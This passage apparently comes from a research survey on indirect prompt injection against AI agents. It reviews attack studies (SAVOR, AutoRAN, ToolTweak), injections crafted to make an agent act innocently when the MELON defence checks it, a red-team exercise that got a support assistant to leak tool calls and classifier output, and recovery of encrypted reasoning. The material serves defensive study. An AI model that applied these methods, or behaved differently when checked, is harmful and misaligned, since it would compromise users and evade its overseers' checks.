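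Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, automated this kind of preparation in a system called SAVOR. It works in four steps:

1. SAVOR attacks agents on a set of practice cases and records the results.
2. A model describes what the successful injections had in common. For failures, it also reads the record of the agent's run and looks for the cause.
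3. SAVOR turns these notes into general strategies for each type of agent and goal, tests them on further cases and keeps the best.
4. For each new case, it uses the stored strategies to write a single injection. It gets one live attempt and no feedback.

The researchers used Agent Security Bench, which simulates the agent's tools, and OpenClaw-IPI, which runs real ones and checks what they did. The new cases involved malicious tools or goals that SAVOR had not practised on. The table compares SAVOR with a fixed injection and with two attacks, IterInject and RedAgent, that could query the live target up to five times. The researchers adapted RedAgent from jailbreaks. The figures are averages over two simple defences.

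| Test | Target | Fixed text, one attempt | RedAgent, up to five | IterInject, up to five | SAVOR, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 80.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.3% | 41.8% | 39.5% | 57.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | GPT-5.4-mini | 47.0% | 53.3% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.7% | 45.8% | 60.8% | 82.5% |
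| OpenClaw-IPI | Qwen3.5-Flash | 26.7% | 47.5% | 34.2% | 60.8% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 21.7% | 41.7% | 49.2% |

SAVOR did better with one live attempt than either rival did with five. It still needed many attempts, but made them in advance on 1,600 practice cases for Agent Security Bench and 480 for OpenClaw-IPI.

It is less clear how much SAVOR gained from reading failed runs. In one OpenClaw-IPI setting, strategies based only on successes or only on failures each worked 66.7% of the time, while strategies based on both reached 81.7%. On Agent Security Bench, combining the two did slightly worse than using either alone.

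Some of SAVOR's leads over its rivals are also uncertain, because Hou and colleagues ran each test once and each OpenClaw-IPI result under a single defence comes from only 60 cases. They treat the narrowest leads as ties. Agent Security Bench makes attacks easier by adding the injection to several tool outputs instead of one. In both sets of tests, the attacker knew the user's request and the agent's role.

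A limit on live attempts would still help against an attacker who relies on luck. Someone with a 1% chance per try would succeed about 14% of the time with 15 tries and 1% of the time with one. But if an attacker has rehearsed an injection until it works half the time, a limit of one live attempt still leaves a 50% chance of success. A limit per victim also does little against someone who emails thousands of people and doesn't care which attack works.

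Rehearsal works best on the same model the victim uses. Jain and colleagues replayed the full, unchanged series of inputs from each of 62 successful attacks. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original target but only 12% of the time against the other two models. In one large exception, attacks developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. These replays could use every input from the original attack, so a single live attempt would probably do worse.

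To hold back an attacker who rehearses, a provider would have to limit practice runs as well as live attempts, for example by watching for accounts that repeatedly receive slightly different versions of the same injection. It could do this only on its own service, so an attacker could still practice on a downloaded open-weight model.

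## How much does hiding the steps reduce attacks?

A provider that can't stop attackers from practising could still show them less of what happens in each practice run. An ablation would measure the benefit directly by changing only what the attacker can see, while keeping the attacker, the target and the number of tries the same. Few researchers have run one. The clearest example concerns jailbreaks, and the closest experiments on agents either hide several parts of the trace at once or hide something other than the agent's steps.

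### AutoRAN without the target's reasoning

*AutoRAN* describes a jailbreak method that answers the concerns a model voices when it refuses. The attacker is a small open-weight model, modified so that it rarely refuses anything. Given a harmful request, it writes its own rough plan for carrying out the request, then presents this to the target as material for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Its next move depends on the target's reaction:

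- If the target refuses without showing any reasoning, the attacker starts again with a new framing.
- If the target refuses and shows its reasoning, the attacker looks for the specific concern and adds a justification that answers it.
- If the target answers but gives little useful detail, the attacker makes the request more explicit.

Each attempt is a new conversation, so the target doesn't remember the earlier ones. The attacker has up to ten attempts per request.

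In the ablation, the researchers hid the target's reasoning, so the attacker could no longer address its specific concerns. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three standard sets of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the results. The last column shows the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Test set | Target | Success, reasoning visible | Success, reasoning hidden | Successes lost | Queries, visible and hidden |
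|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50 prompts) | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 2 | 1.70, 1.86 |
| AdvBench | Claude 3.7 | 96% | 92% | 2 | 1.68, 1.93 |
| StrongReject (54 prompts) | o4-mini | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1 | 1.35, 1.42 |
| StrongReject | Claude 3.7 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 2 | 1.56, 1.76 |
| HarmBench (50 prompts) | o4-mini | 100% | 96% | 2 | 1.60, 1.82 |
| HarmBench | Claude 3.7 | 92% | 86% | 3 | 1.76, 1.98 |

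Hiding the reasoning reduced the number of successful attacks in all six comparisons, but never by more than three. In total, the attacker succeeded 297 times out of 308 with the reasoning visible and 285 times with it hidden. Successful attacks took 5% to 15% more queries when the reasoning was hidden.

Differences this small could be noise, but a small real effect seems more likely than none. If hiding the reasoning made no difference, six falls in six comparisons would be about as likely as six heads in a row, or 1 in 64. The comparisons aren't fully independent, though, because the two models faced the same prompts.

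The researchers also retested o4-mini on fresh samples of 50 prompts with its reasoning visible. They report that the success rate changed by 2 points on each test set, half as much as it fell on AdvBench and HarmBench when the reasoning was hidden. These figures don't quite match the ablation. The reported average and spread for HarmBench imply that the two runs scored 96% and 98%, but the ablation lists the original run at 100%. The rise in queries looks more reliable. A fresh sample changed o4-mini's average number of queries by about 0.04 at most, while hiding the reasoning raised it by 0.07 to 0.22.

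### Why the drop may be misleading

When attack success rates are near 100%, seeing the reasoning can't raise them much. On HarmBench, 31 of the 50 attacks on o4-mini worked on the first try, before the attacker had any reasoning to read. The effect of hiding the reasoning looks larger in the number of failed attacks, which roughly doubled, from 11 to 23.

A fairer test would count only the attacks in which the attacker used the target's reasoning. *AutoRAN* reports that the attacker answered a concern from that reasoning in about 51 of its successful attacks on these two models. With the reasoning hidden, it had 12 fewer successes. If all 12 came from those 51, hiding the reasoning stopped about a quarter of the attacks that had used it, and the attacker found another way to succeed in the rest.

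Testing an attack only on an easy target can understate how much its components matter. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues removed both the training and the guessing model from their attack. Its success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points against GPT-4.1-nano, but by about 20 against GPT-5-nano, which is harder to attack.

The query counts in AutoRAN's ablation probably understate the effect too. They leave out attacks that the attacker itself judged unsuccessful, so a request that used up all ten attempts would not raise the average.

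The AutoRAN ablation may exaggerate how much hiding the reasoning hurts an attacker. When the reasoning is hidden, AutoRAN starts again after a refusal, even if the refusal gives a reason. A better-designed attacker would read the refusal and might recover some of the lost successes.

The paper doesn't specify whether the attacker read raw reasoning or summaries. For o4-mini it was presumably summaries, since OpenAI withholds the raw text. For Claude 3.7 it may have been the raw reasoning, which Anthropic displayed in full when it released the model. Hiding the reasoning reduced the attacker's successes by seven against Claude and five against o4-mini. The difference between those reductions is too small to show whether raw reasoning is more useful to an attacker than summaries.

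The attacker's own plan mattered far more than the target's reasoning. When the researchers removed the plan, the success rate on AdvBench fell to 12% for o4-mini, 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8% for OpenAI's o3. A provider can't hide that plan, because the attacker writes it. In an appendix, the researchers nevertheless argue that many attacks on the more robust models "would fail" if the target's reasoning were hidden. The ablation results contradict this, at least for the two models in the table. *BrainwashedLLM* (2026) describes a jailbreak that the attacker can prepare without querying the target, but it is a different method, so it can't show how much hiding the reasoning would hinder AutoRAN.

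It is unclear how well these findings carry over to agents. An injection has to get through more stages than a jailbreak, and a trace can show where it failed, so hiding the trace might hurt an injection attacker more. The SIRAJ experiment offers some support, though its tests also included jailbreaks. Its attacker gained somewhat more from seeing full trajectories than AutoRAN did from seeing the target's reasoning. But SIRAJ hid the tool calls, tool outputs and replies together, so we can't tell how much each one helped the attacker.

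### ToolTweak: hiding the surroundings

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) varies how much an attacker knows when trying to make agents choose one tool over its rivals. The attacker offers a tool on an online marketplace, where an agent picks from five that do the same job. The attacker can change the tool's name and description but not the inputs it accepts. In each of ten rounds, the attacker uses a model to rewrite the name and description based on how often the agent chose the tool. The description only promotes the tool and contains no hidden task, so the attack is closer to misleading advertising than to prompt injection.

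With full information, the attacker also saw the rival tools and ten sample user queries. The researchers reduced this information in several ways, testing only DeepSeek's chat model.

| What the attacker knew | How often the agent chose the tool |
|---|---|
| No attack | 20% |
| Usage statistics only | about 60% |
| No rival tools | about 73% |
| Two sample queries instead of ten | about 74% |
| Full information | about 82% |

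With only usage statistics, the attack gained about 40 points, compared with 61 for the full attack. These statistics let the attacker see partial progress, because they show the share of 100 queries in which the agent chose the tool.

A fixed text did even better than the attacker that had only statistics. Sneh and colleagues added the same few sentences of praise to every tool's description, with no feedback, and DeepSeek chose the promoted tool 69% of the time. So an attacker with very little information could have done better by copying a known trick than by adapting. The full attack beat the fixed text on DeepSeek, but the fixed text did better on the other five models in the study.

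Sneh and colleagues removed information about the agent's surroundings (the other tools and what users ask for). Their attacker did not see the agent's reasoning in any version. In the inbox example, this is like hiding the other messages and the user's request from the sender of the delivery notice, rather than hiding how the assistant handled the notice. The 20-point drop suggests that details about the surroundings help attackers, but it doesn't measure how much seeing the trace would help them.

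### MELON: hiding the design

In one comparison, Nasr and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about a defence called MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from an injection.

The attacker succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without knowing how MELON worked. By trial and error, it found injections that triggered the harmful call only in the real run. When the researchers gave the attacker MELON's paper and code, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

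Knowing the design therefore gave attackers a 19-point advantage, but this differs from the advantage of watching the agent work, because an attacker can learn the design from a published paper without seeing any of the agent's traces. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes attackers who know only an agent's tools and general behaviour from those who also know its defence.

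The two advantages can overlap, because a log that displayed both of MELON's runs would reveal how the defence works, even to someone who had never heard of it. Hiding the log would keep the design secret only until the attacker learned it elsewhere. The 76% also shows that most attacks still worked when the design was secret.

### When detail fails to help

More information helps an attacker little if the attacker uses it badly. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested this with GCG, an attack that normally uses gradients from inside the target model to choose changes to its string of added text. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, GCG succeeded about 25% of the time with gradients and about 33% of the time when it proposed changes at random instead.

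*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from training two attackers. One learned only from whether past attacks had succeeded, and the other learned from how far each had got. The second attacker pushed agents further towards the harmful action but completed fewer attacks. It completed more attacks than the first only after the researchers gave large differences in progress more weight than small ones, which were often noise. With this change, it completed 41.8% of its attacks.

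Related areas of security offer cleaner comparisons between detailed and pass/fail feedback. *Proteus* (Zhou, 2026) studied attackers who submit malicious add-ons for agents to a marketplace that screens them. An attacker that read the screening software's detailed findings improved faster over five rounds than one that learned only whether the add-on was accepted. In *BypassGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can get past security software, pass/fail feedback brought no overall gain over a single submission, while detailed feedback added one success in 18 for one model and three in 18 for another.

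### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to hide an agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs one at a time during injection attacks. Recent studies tend to show the attacker everything at once. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), the attacker can query the agent repeatedly and observe both its whole run and the outcome. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, by Mao and colleagues, the attacker also learns from both the available trace and the outcome.

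Some ablations change both the feedback and the number of attempts. *IterInject* (Chen et al.) reports that disguised injections caused direct harm in 24% of cases on Qwen3.5-27B, and in 67% once the attacker could rewrite them. But rewriting gave the attacker both a diagnosis and extra tries, so the 43-point gain can't be attributed to the diagnosis alone.

The missing experiment would keep the attacker, the agent and the number of tries the same across conditions, and reveal one more layer of the trace in each condition than in the last.

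| Condition | What the attacker receives after each attempt | Who sees roughly this much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the attack succeeded | A sender who watches for a forwarded bank statement |
| 2 | Also the agent's final reply | A user of a product that hides every step |
| 3 | Also the tool calls with their arguments | A user who sees a short history of actions |
| 4 | Also the tool outputs | A user who can expand that history |
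| 5 | Also a summary of the reasoning | A user of a product that displays summaries |
| 6 | The raw reasoning instead of the summary | Someone running an open-weight model |

Each layer is added on top of the earlier ones, so its measured effect depends on the order. A summary of the reasoning may help the attacker a great deal on its own but add little once the attacker has seen the tool calls. A further condition should therefore show the summary without the tool calls and outputs.

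Another useful test would be to give some attackers a trace from a different attempt. If they did as well as attackers with the correct trace, the traces would be helping them get general ideas about the agent rather than diagnose each failure.

The experiment must use the same attacker model throughout, because the model strongly affects the success rate. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of reusable injections against Qwen3-4B rose from 11% to 45%, a larger change than any of the ablations above found from showing the attacker more. The starting texts must also be the same, and every attacker should remember its own earlier attempts so that the experiment doesn't partly measure memory.

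Scoring needs care because the model that grades each attempt often reads the agent's run. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, the grader saw the user's task and the agent's response and tool calls, then gave the attacker a score from 1 to 10. Such a score would leak information about the hidden steps to an attacker who was supposed to see only the final reply. In each condition, the grader should see no more than the attacker does. Hou and colleagues set a useful example by listing everything their attack generator may read, from the user's task to the agent's public role.

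The agent must behave identically throughout. Switching off its reasoning can change how it responds to an injection, so researchers should leave the reasoning on and hide it from the attacker. They can check finished injections with the replay method that Jia and colleagues used, which also lets them confirm that the prompt matches the original exactly. Replay works even for models that researchers can reach only through a provider's servers. It would be unsuitable for the practice rounds, though, because it always starts the agent at the injection, so the agent never has the chance to leave the message unopened.

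The experiment should report both the success rate and the average number of queries, and include failures in both. Suppose the attacker can make up to 20 queries in each of 100 cases. With the steps visible, it succeeds in 60 cases after an average of 5 queries. With the steps hidden, it succeeds in 40 cases after an average of 4 queries. The average is lower because only the easy cases still succeed. Averaging only the successes would therefore make it seem that hiding the steps helps the attacker. If each failure counts as 20 queries, the averages are 11 with the steps visible and 13.6 with them hidden.

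The results of these searches depend heavily on luck, so each search needs repeating. Hofer and colleagues ran four separate searches for each of 80 test cases and tried every finished injection six times. Against GPT-5, task-specific and reusable injections each succeeded in about 5% of trials, but the task-specific ones worked at least once in about 14% of the test cases and the reusable ones in 30%. Both measures are needed to show how unreliable the injections were and how many cases were vulnerable.

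The targets should be neither too easy nor nearly impossible to attack. If about half the attacks succeed, researchers would need roughly 385 test cases per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 1,560 for a 5-point difference. With 50 cases per condition, the size of two of AutoRAN's test sets, the difference would have to be about 26 points for the same chance of detection. These figures assume that each condition uses different cases. Using the same cases in every condition would reduce the number needed. AgentDojo alone has more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacks.

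Outside researchers could run all six conditions on an open-weight model, but for a closed model only the developer could supply the raw reasoning. OpenAI already has an attacker that reads its targets' traces, so it could run much of this experiment by withholding parts of those traces from the attacker.

The most informative comparison may be between attackers who see only the final reply and those who see the whole trace. If their success rates were close, hiding the steps would do little to reduce attacks, because the reply has to stay visible to users. If attackers succeeded much more often when they could see tool outputs, hiding only the reasoning would leave the most useful feedback visible.

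## How do outsiders get to see steps that were meant to be hidden?

A product may leave an agent's steps off the screen while its software still sends them to the user's computer, writes them to a log or passes them to an outside tool. Outsiders can also get an agent to disclose its steps, or infer them from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. Only some of these leaks would give an attacker the steps soon enough to help with the next attempt.

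### Traffic on the attacker's own machine

Encryption protects traffic between a user's computer and a provider from anyone intercepting it, but not from the computer's owner. If part of an agent runs on that computer, the owner can usually inspect what that part sends and receives. Researchers have done this with products in everyday use. Guardio inspected Comet's traffic, and Chen and colleagues inspected Claude Code's to learn its message formats for IterInject.

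This channel exposes whatever the provider sends to the user's machine, even if the product doesn't display it. The provider can close the channel by not sending the hidden steps. For example, an email assistant that does all its work on the company's servers doesn't need to send its reasoning to the user's browser.

Employers can see some of an agent's actions without reading its traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding agents that employees run without approval, describes monitoring software that records when a program looks up a model provider's address and when it starts other programs. An outside attacker would have to break into those records to see the same actions.

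### Requests to a server the attacker runs

An agent that opens a web page sends a request to the site's server, and an agent that calls an outside tool sends the arguments to whoever runs the tool. The server's operator sees each request as it arrives. If the delivery notice linked to a page on the sender's website and the assistant opened the link, the sender would know within seconds that the assistant had read at least that far.

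Every web agent works this way, so this needs no demonstration. It is also one of the few channels that would work on the victim's account as well as in a rehearsal. But an attacker learns little from each request. In AdapTools, knowing the last tool the agent had called brought only a modest gain. The attacker learns even less when no request arrives, because the assistant may have left the message unopened or read it and ignored the link.

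An injection can also make an agent disclose its own methods. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in the saved record of a long research run. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the run in Claude Code, it kept a log of its methods and uploaded the log to the researchers' server after every change. The model and software were real products, but the victim was a test setup.

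An attacker in that position would receive ongoing reports on the agent's work, but only because the injection had already succeeded. They would receive no report when an injection failed, and they most need to understand the failures.

### Logs that anyone can read

Many software projects run tests and other routine jobs on services such as GitHub Actions, which keep a log of each job. A project can run a coding agent the same way, for instance whenever someone reports a bug. If the project is public and prints the agent's steps to the log, the person who wrote the bug report can read what the agent did with it. That log would be very useful to an attacker, because it would show how the real target, rather than a copy of it, had handled the attacker's text.

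How much a build log exposes depends on the project's settings, and careful maintainers would print only the result. We can infer the risk from how public logs work, but not how many projects are exposed or whether attackers use the logs.

The evidence is better for session logs that people share online. Researchers and developers publish complete agent sessions so that others can check or continue the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of them from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. All came from Claude, GPT or Gemini models and still contained encrypted reasoning. Much of the rest of such a log is plain text, so a reader can follow the tool calls and outputs without decrypting anything.

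An attacker could use logs of strangers' sessions to learn an agent's tool names, message formats and typical behavior. But those logs will rarely contain the attacker's own injection, so they will rarely show why it failed.

### Packet sizes and timing

Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much someone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi, could learn from these sizes and timings. They asked 28 commercially available models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 wordings and repeating each 100 times. They mixed these conversations with about 11,700 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the ones about money laundering from the encrypted traffic.

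For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the right conversations without raising false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models.

That projection is fragile because even a test with no false alarms in 11,700 unrelated conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an observer would get two or three false alarms for each money-laundering conversation on the network, and would miss most of those conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

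OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding a random amount of padding to each piece of a reply. On one model hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical with current techniques. Sending several words at a time or adding fake packets also helped, but neither stopped the leak.

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), tools have characteristic delays, and the order of an agent's steps leaves a recognisable pattern. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites AgentPrint, a method that achieved an F1 score of 0.866 at identifying which agent had produced a stretch of traffic, where 1 would mean no wrong or missed identifications. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026)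 tests whether an observer can also infer what task a group of agents is working on.

I think this is mainly a privacy problem for users. The sender of the delivery notice is rarely on the victim's network, and in a rehearsal can learn more from the screen than from the packets. Traffic patterns might show that an agent took an extra step, but not which words made the agent suspicious.

An ordinary user can also learn something about hidden reasoning from how long a reply takes. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on his blog Cryptography Engineering, describes a model that was given a secret and instructed not to disclose it. Green made the amount of hidden reasoning depend on the secret. The reply stayed the same, but the length of the wait revealed the secret one bit at a time. He tested this through the developer interfaces, not on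 the public ChatGPT or Claude websites.

An attacker testing an injection could also time the agent's replies. A long pause might mean that the agent considered the instruction instead of overlooking it. It might also mean that a tool was slow, so the attacker would need many runs to learn anything from the timing.

### The assistant that refused 130 times

In November 2026, the security company Quarkslab published an account of a product that disclosed its own steps. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, on the pre-production version of a customer's support assistant. The assistant had access to tools and internal documents, and several specialised agents worked behind it.

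The assistant's standing instructions included a rule against discussing its internal workings. In the first 129 attempts, Quarkslab asked the assistant to say something about itself, and every attempt failed. Quarkslab then tried requests that specified the form of the answer without asking for any internal information. The first of these failed, but the second produced a leak.

The assistant then disclosed its tool calls and their arguments, the documents it retrieved, the agents it consisted of, and the output of its safety classifier. Some of the documents were internal procedures for support staff. Across more than 200 attempts, it never disclosed its standing instructions.

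According to El Yadini, the rule applied to the question but not to the answer. The fix was an output filter, which is software outside the model that checks each reply and removes internal data before the user sees it. El Yadini considers this the only reliable fix and doesn't blame LangChain, the widely used framework the assistant ran on.

The published demonstration uses a replica of the assistant, set at a made-up health insurer and running on GPT-4.1-mini, because the customer's details are confidential. El Yadini notes that the replica is simpler than the real target and shows how the leak works but not how often it would succeed. The evidence from real systems therefore comes from a single assistant, and Quarkslab didn't know which model it used.

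The classifier output would probably help an injection attacker most. Nasr and colleagues list a security filter's confidence among the signals that can guide an automated search. An attacker who saw the classifier's output immediately, as part of each reply, could keep rewording a message until the classifier stopped flagging it, even if the assistant's refusals all sounded the same.

A filter works only if it recognises internal data in whatever form the model writes it. Developers can partly avoid this problem by giving the model less to disclose. For instance, they can send a safety classifier's verdict to the surrounding software without showing it to the model that talks to the user.

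*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates how attackers could use leaked tool outputs. In its example, a fictional travel assistant reveals its tool names and, after an ordinary test payment, the raw output of its payment tool. The attacker copies the format to forge a payment record, and the assistant books a flight that nobody has paid for. Amit mainly recommends that the booking system check the payment itself. The example shows why the format of a tool output can matter, but not how many real assistants would accept a forged record. Amit works for Akamai, which sells a product to detect such attacks.

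### Does encrypted reasoning stay secret?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send encrypted reasoning to developers' software, which returns it with the next request so that the providers don't have to store it. This also suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data. The encryption is meant to stop customers from reading or changing the reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues found that the providers had not tied these blocks firmly enough to the account, conversation and model that produced them, so someone who obtained a block could use the provider's service to recover its text. The attack worked on models from all three companies in early July 2026.

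The recovered text seems to have been close to the original reasoning. In a post for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that, across 120 programming problems per model, the median recovered text was as long as the original, and 82% to 89% of the texts were within 5% of the original length. The researchers didn't have the original text, so they couldn't check whether the words matched too.

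The recovered reasoning was also about five times as long as the providers' summaries, and sometimes differed from them in content. On one geometry problem, the summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning described a methodical solution, but the recovered text began with the correct answer, which the model had recognised from a past competition. An attacker who reads only summaries may therefore get an incomplete or inaccurate account of why an injection failed.

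### What the published blocks contained

The researchers then recovered the text of 315,320 reasoning blocks from the 6,708 published sessions. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to services. Private items appeared in 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%).

Those totals include test sessions in which the agent worked for an invented person with an invented passport and payment card. Real users' sessions contained 62 keys for online services, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, along with names, home addresses and email addresses. A language model did the labelling, so the counts are approximate. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

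Of 704 private items found in the recovered reasoning from real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the session, where anyone could have found them. The other 64, about 9%, appeared only in the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model had drawn on its memory of the user, or that the user had removed the items from the visible text before publishing. Some of the 64 could also be errors in the recovered text, but the 640 matches are good evidence that most of the recovered text was genuine, because invented passwords would be very unlikely to match real ones.

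Attempts to remove private details from a session were a common cause of leaks. When a user asked the agent to do this, it reread the session and listed the details in its hidden reasoning. The user could then publish a log that looked clean but contained an encrypted list of everything the agent had removed.

### Fixes and responses

Panfilov and colleagues propose several changes, most of which would make something else harder.

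| Proposed fix | What it would prevent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the customer only a reference number | Recovery from saved or published blocks | More storage and a more complex service |
| Tie each block to the account that created it | Strangers recovering published reasoning | Doesn't stop customers from recovering their own |
| Tie each block to its conversation and what came before | Moving single blocks into other conversations | Harder to shorten or branch a conversation, or switch models |
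| Stop accepting blocks encrypted with old keys | Recovery of reasoning already online | Customers can't resume old sessions normally |
| Train models to refuse to copy out reasoning | Some attempts that get past the other fixes | Training is unlikely to stop every attempt |

Even with all of these, the researchers consider encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden". A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so there is always a chance that someone will get the model to repeat it. They advise people to remove the reasoning blocks before sharing a session, because people can't read the encrypted blocks to check them for private data.

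In May 2026, Green reported that blocks worked across accounts. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the result, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. After Panfilov and colleagues reported that actual reasoning could be recovered, all three providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attack no longer worked.

Becker (2026) reports in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that the security company Xint found a way around OpenAI's fix in August, and that OpenAI released another fix on 23 October.

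Anthropic now checks that the standing instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the reasoning. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning removed. The check covers every developer account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation-related abuse on new accounts. Developers whose software rewrites earlier parts of a conversation may have to change that software.

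Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, reports Anthropic's claim that its defences have reduced suspected extraction of reasoning by up to 99%. That figure is a best case, and it would leave out any extraction that Anthropic did not detect.

### Is elicited reasoning the real reasoning?

A user can also try to get a model to write its reasoning in the visible reply. The text may look convincing, but the model could have made it up for the occasion. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) test this on Qwen3, an open-weight model whose internal reasoning they could record. They compare three texts for each problem:

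- **Normal reasoning:** what the model writes internally when it receives only the problem.
- **Prompted reasoning:** what it writes internally when it also receives the prompt meant to draw the reasoning out.
- **Visible reasoning:** what it then shows the user.

If the researchers had compared only the normal and visible reasoning, they couldn't have explained a mismatch, because the model might have misreported its reasoning or the prompt might have made it reason differently.

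They measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Identical texts score 1, while "the sender is unknown" and "the sender looks unknown" score 0.75 because they share three of their four words in the same order.

The table gives average scores for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 500 problems. One column is for a simple request for the model to repeat its reasoning, and the other is for the prompting method that produced visible reasoning closest to the internal text.

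| Texts compared | Simple request | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and prompted reasoning | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Visible and normal reasoning | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Prompted and normal reasoning | 0.38 | 0.26 |

With the best method, the visible text was much closer to what the model had written internally in the same run. But the method also changed the internal reasoning, whose similarity to the model's normal reasoning fell from 0.38 to 0.26. A perfect score was never likely, since a model words its reasoning differently even when it solves the same problem twice.

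The visible reasoning was still very useful for distillation. A smaller model trained on it did 2.09 times as well as one trained on answers alone, and reached 96.7% of the performance of one trained on the real internal reasoning. Text can teach a model to solve mathematics problems without matching the original reasoning, as long as its method works. An injection attacker, however, needs to know why a particular attempt failed.

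The change in the internal reasoning is a serious drawback for that purpose. Suppose the sender of the delivery notice rehearses with an extra prompt that makes the assistant display its reasoning. The prompt might also change how the assistant handles the notice. The sender could then revise the notice to address an objection that the victim's assistant, running without the prompt, would never raise. The sender can check for this by running the same notice without the prompt and comparing the outcomes.

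Lu and colleagues tested the method on reasoning problems, not on agents or injections. They also left out commercial models, whose terms restrict this kind of extraction, so their results don't show that the method would work on a deployed product.

### Live feedback and later recovery

To guide the next rewrite, a leak has to concern the attacker's own attempt and arrive before the attacker tries again.

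| Source | When the attacker sees it | Does it cover the attacker's own attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the attacker's machine | During the run | Yes, in a rehearsal |
| Requests to the attacker's server | During the run | Yes, in a rehearsal or on the victim's account |
| Public build log | During the run or soon after | Yes, if the agent read the attacker's text |
| Internal data in the assistant's replies | With each reply | Yes, in a rehearsal |
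| Packet sizes and timing | During the run | Only from the right place on the network |
| Shared session log, including any reasoning recovered from it | Often long afterwards | Rarely |

The 315,320 published blocks belong in the last row. They were a serious privacy leak, but the sessions were over and had nothing to do with any attacker's injection. At most, they could help an attacker prepare, for instance by providing samples of a closed model's style to imitate.

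The same flaw could have given attackers live feedback if they tested injections on an agent run through their own developer account. They would have received the agent's encrypted reasoning after each attempt and could have recovered it before writing the next version. Cost would not have been an obstacle, since the researchers estimate about $720 for 10,000 long traces, or 7 cents each. An ordinary user of an email assistant would usually not have had this option, because the encrypted blocks go to the company that built the assistant.

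Panfilov and colleagues did not test whether recovered reasoning makes injections more successful.

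## What is lost when the steps are hidden?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fixed the flaw that exposed encrypted reasoning because they intend to keep raw reasoning private. Hiding it makes attacks harder, but it also withholds the reasoning from users who want to know whether an injection has hijacked their agent, researchers who study how models reason, and developers who need to learn why an agent went wrong.

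### What the companies show, and why

The table lists the arrangements for developers in late 2026, according to the published guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, says that DeepSeek and Qwen return their reasoning word for word.

| Company or model | Reasoning a developer can read | Default | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary | None | Some customers must verify their organisation first |
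| Anthropic | A summary written by a second model | None on newer models, a summary on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | Several newer models may refuse to write their reasoning in the reply |
| Google | A summary | None | Available to free and paying customers |
| DeepSeek, Qwen | The raw text | The raw text | None, and anyone can run the open-weight versions |

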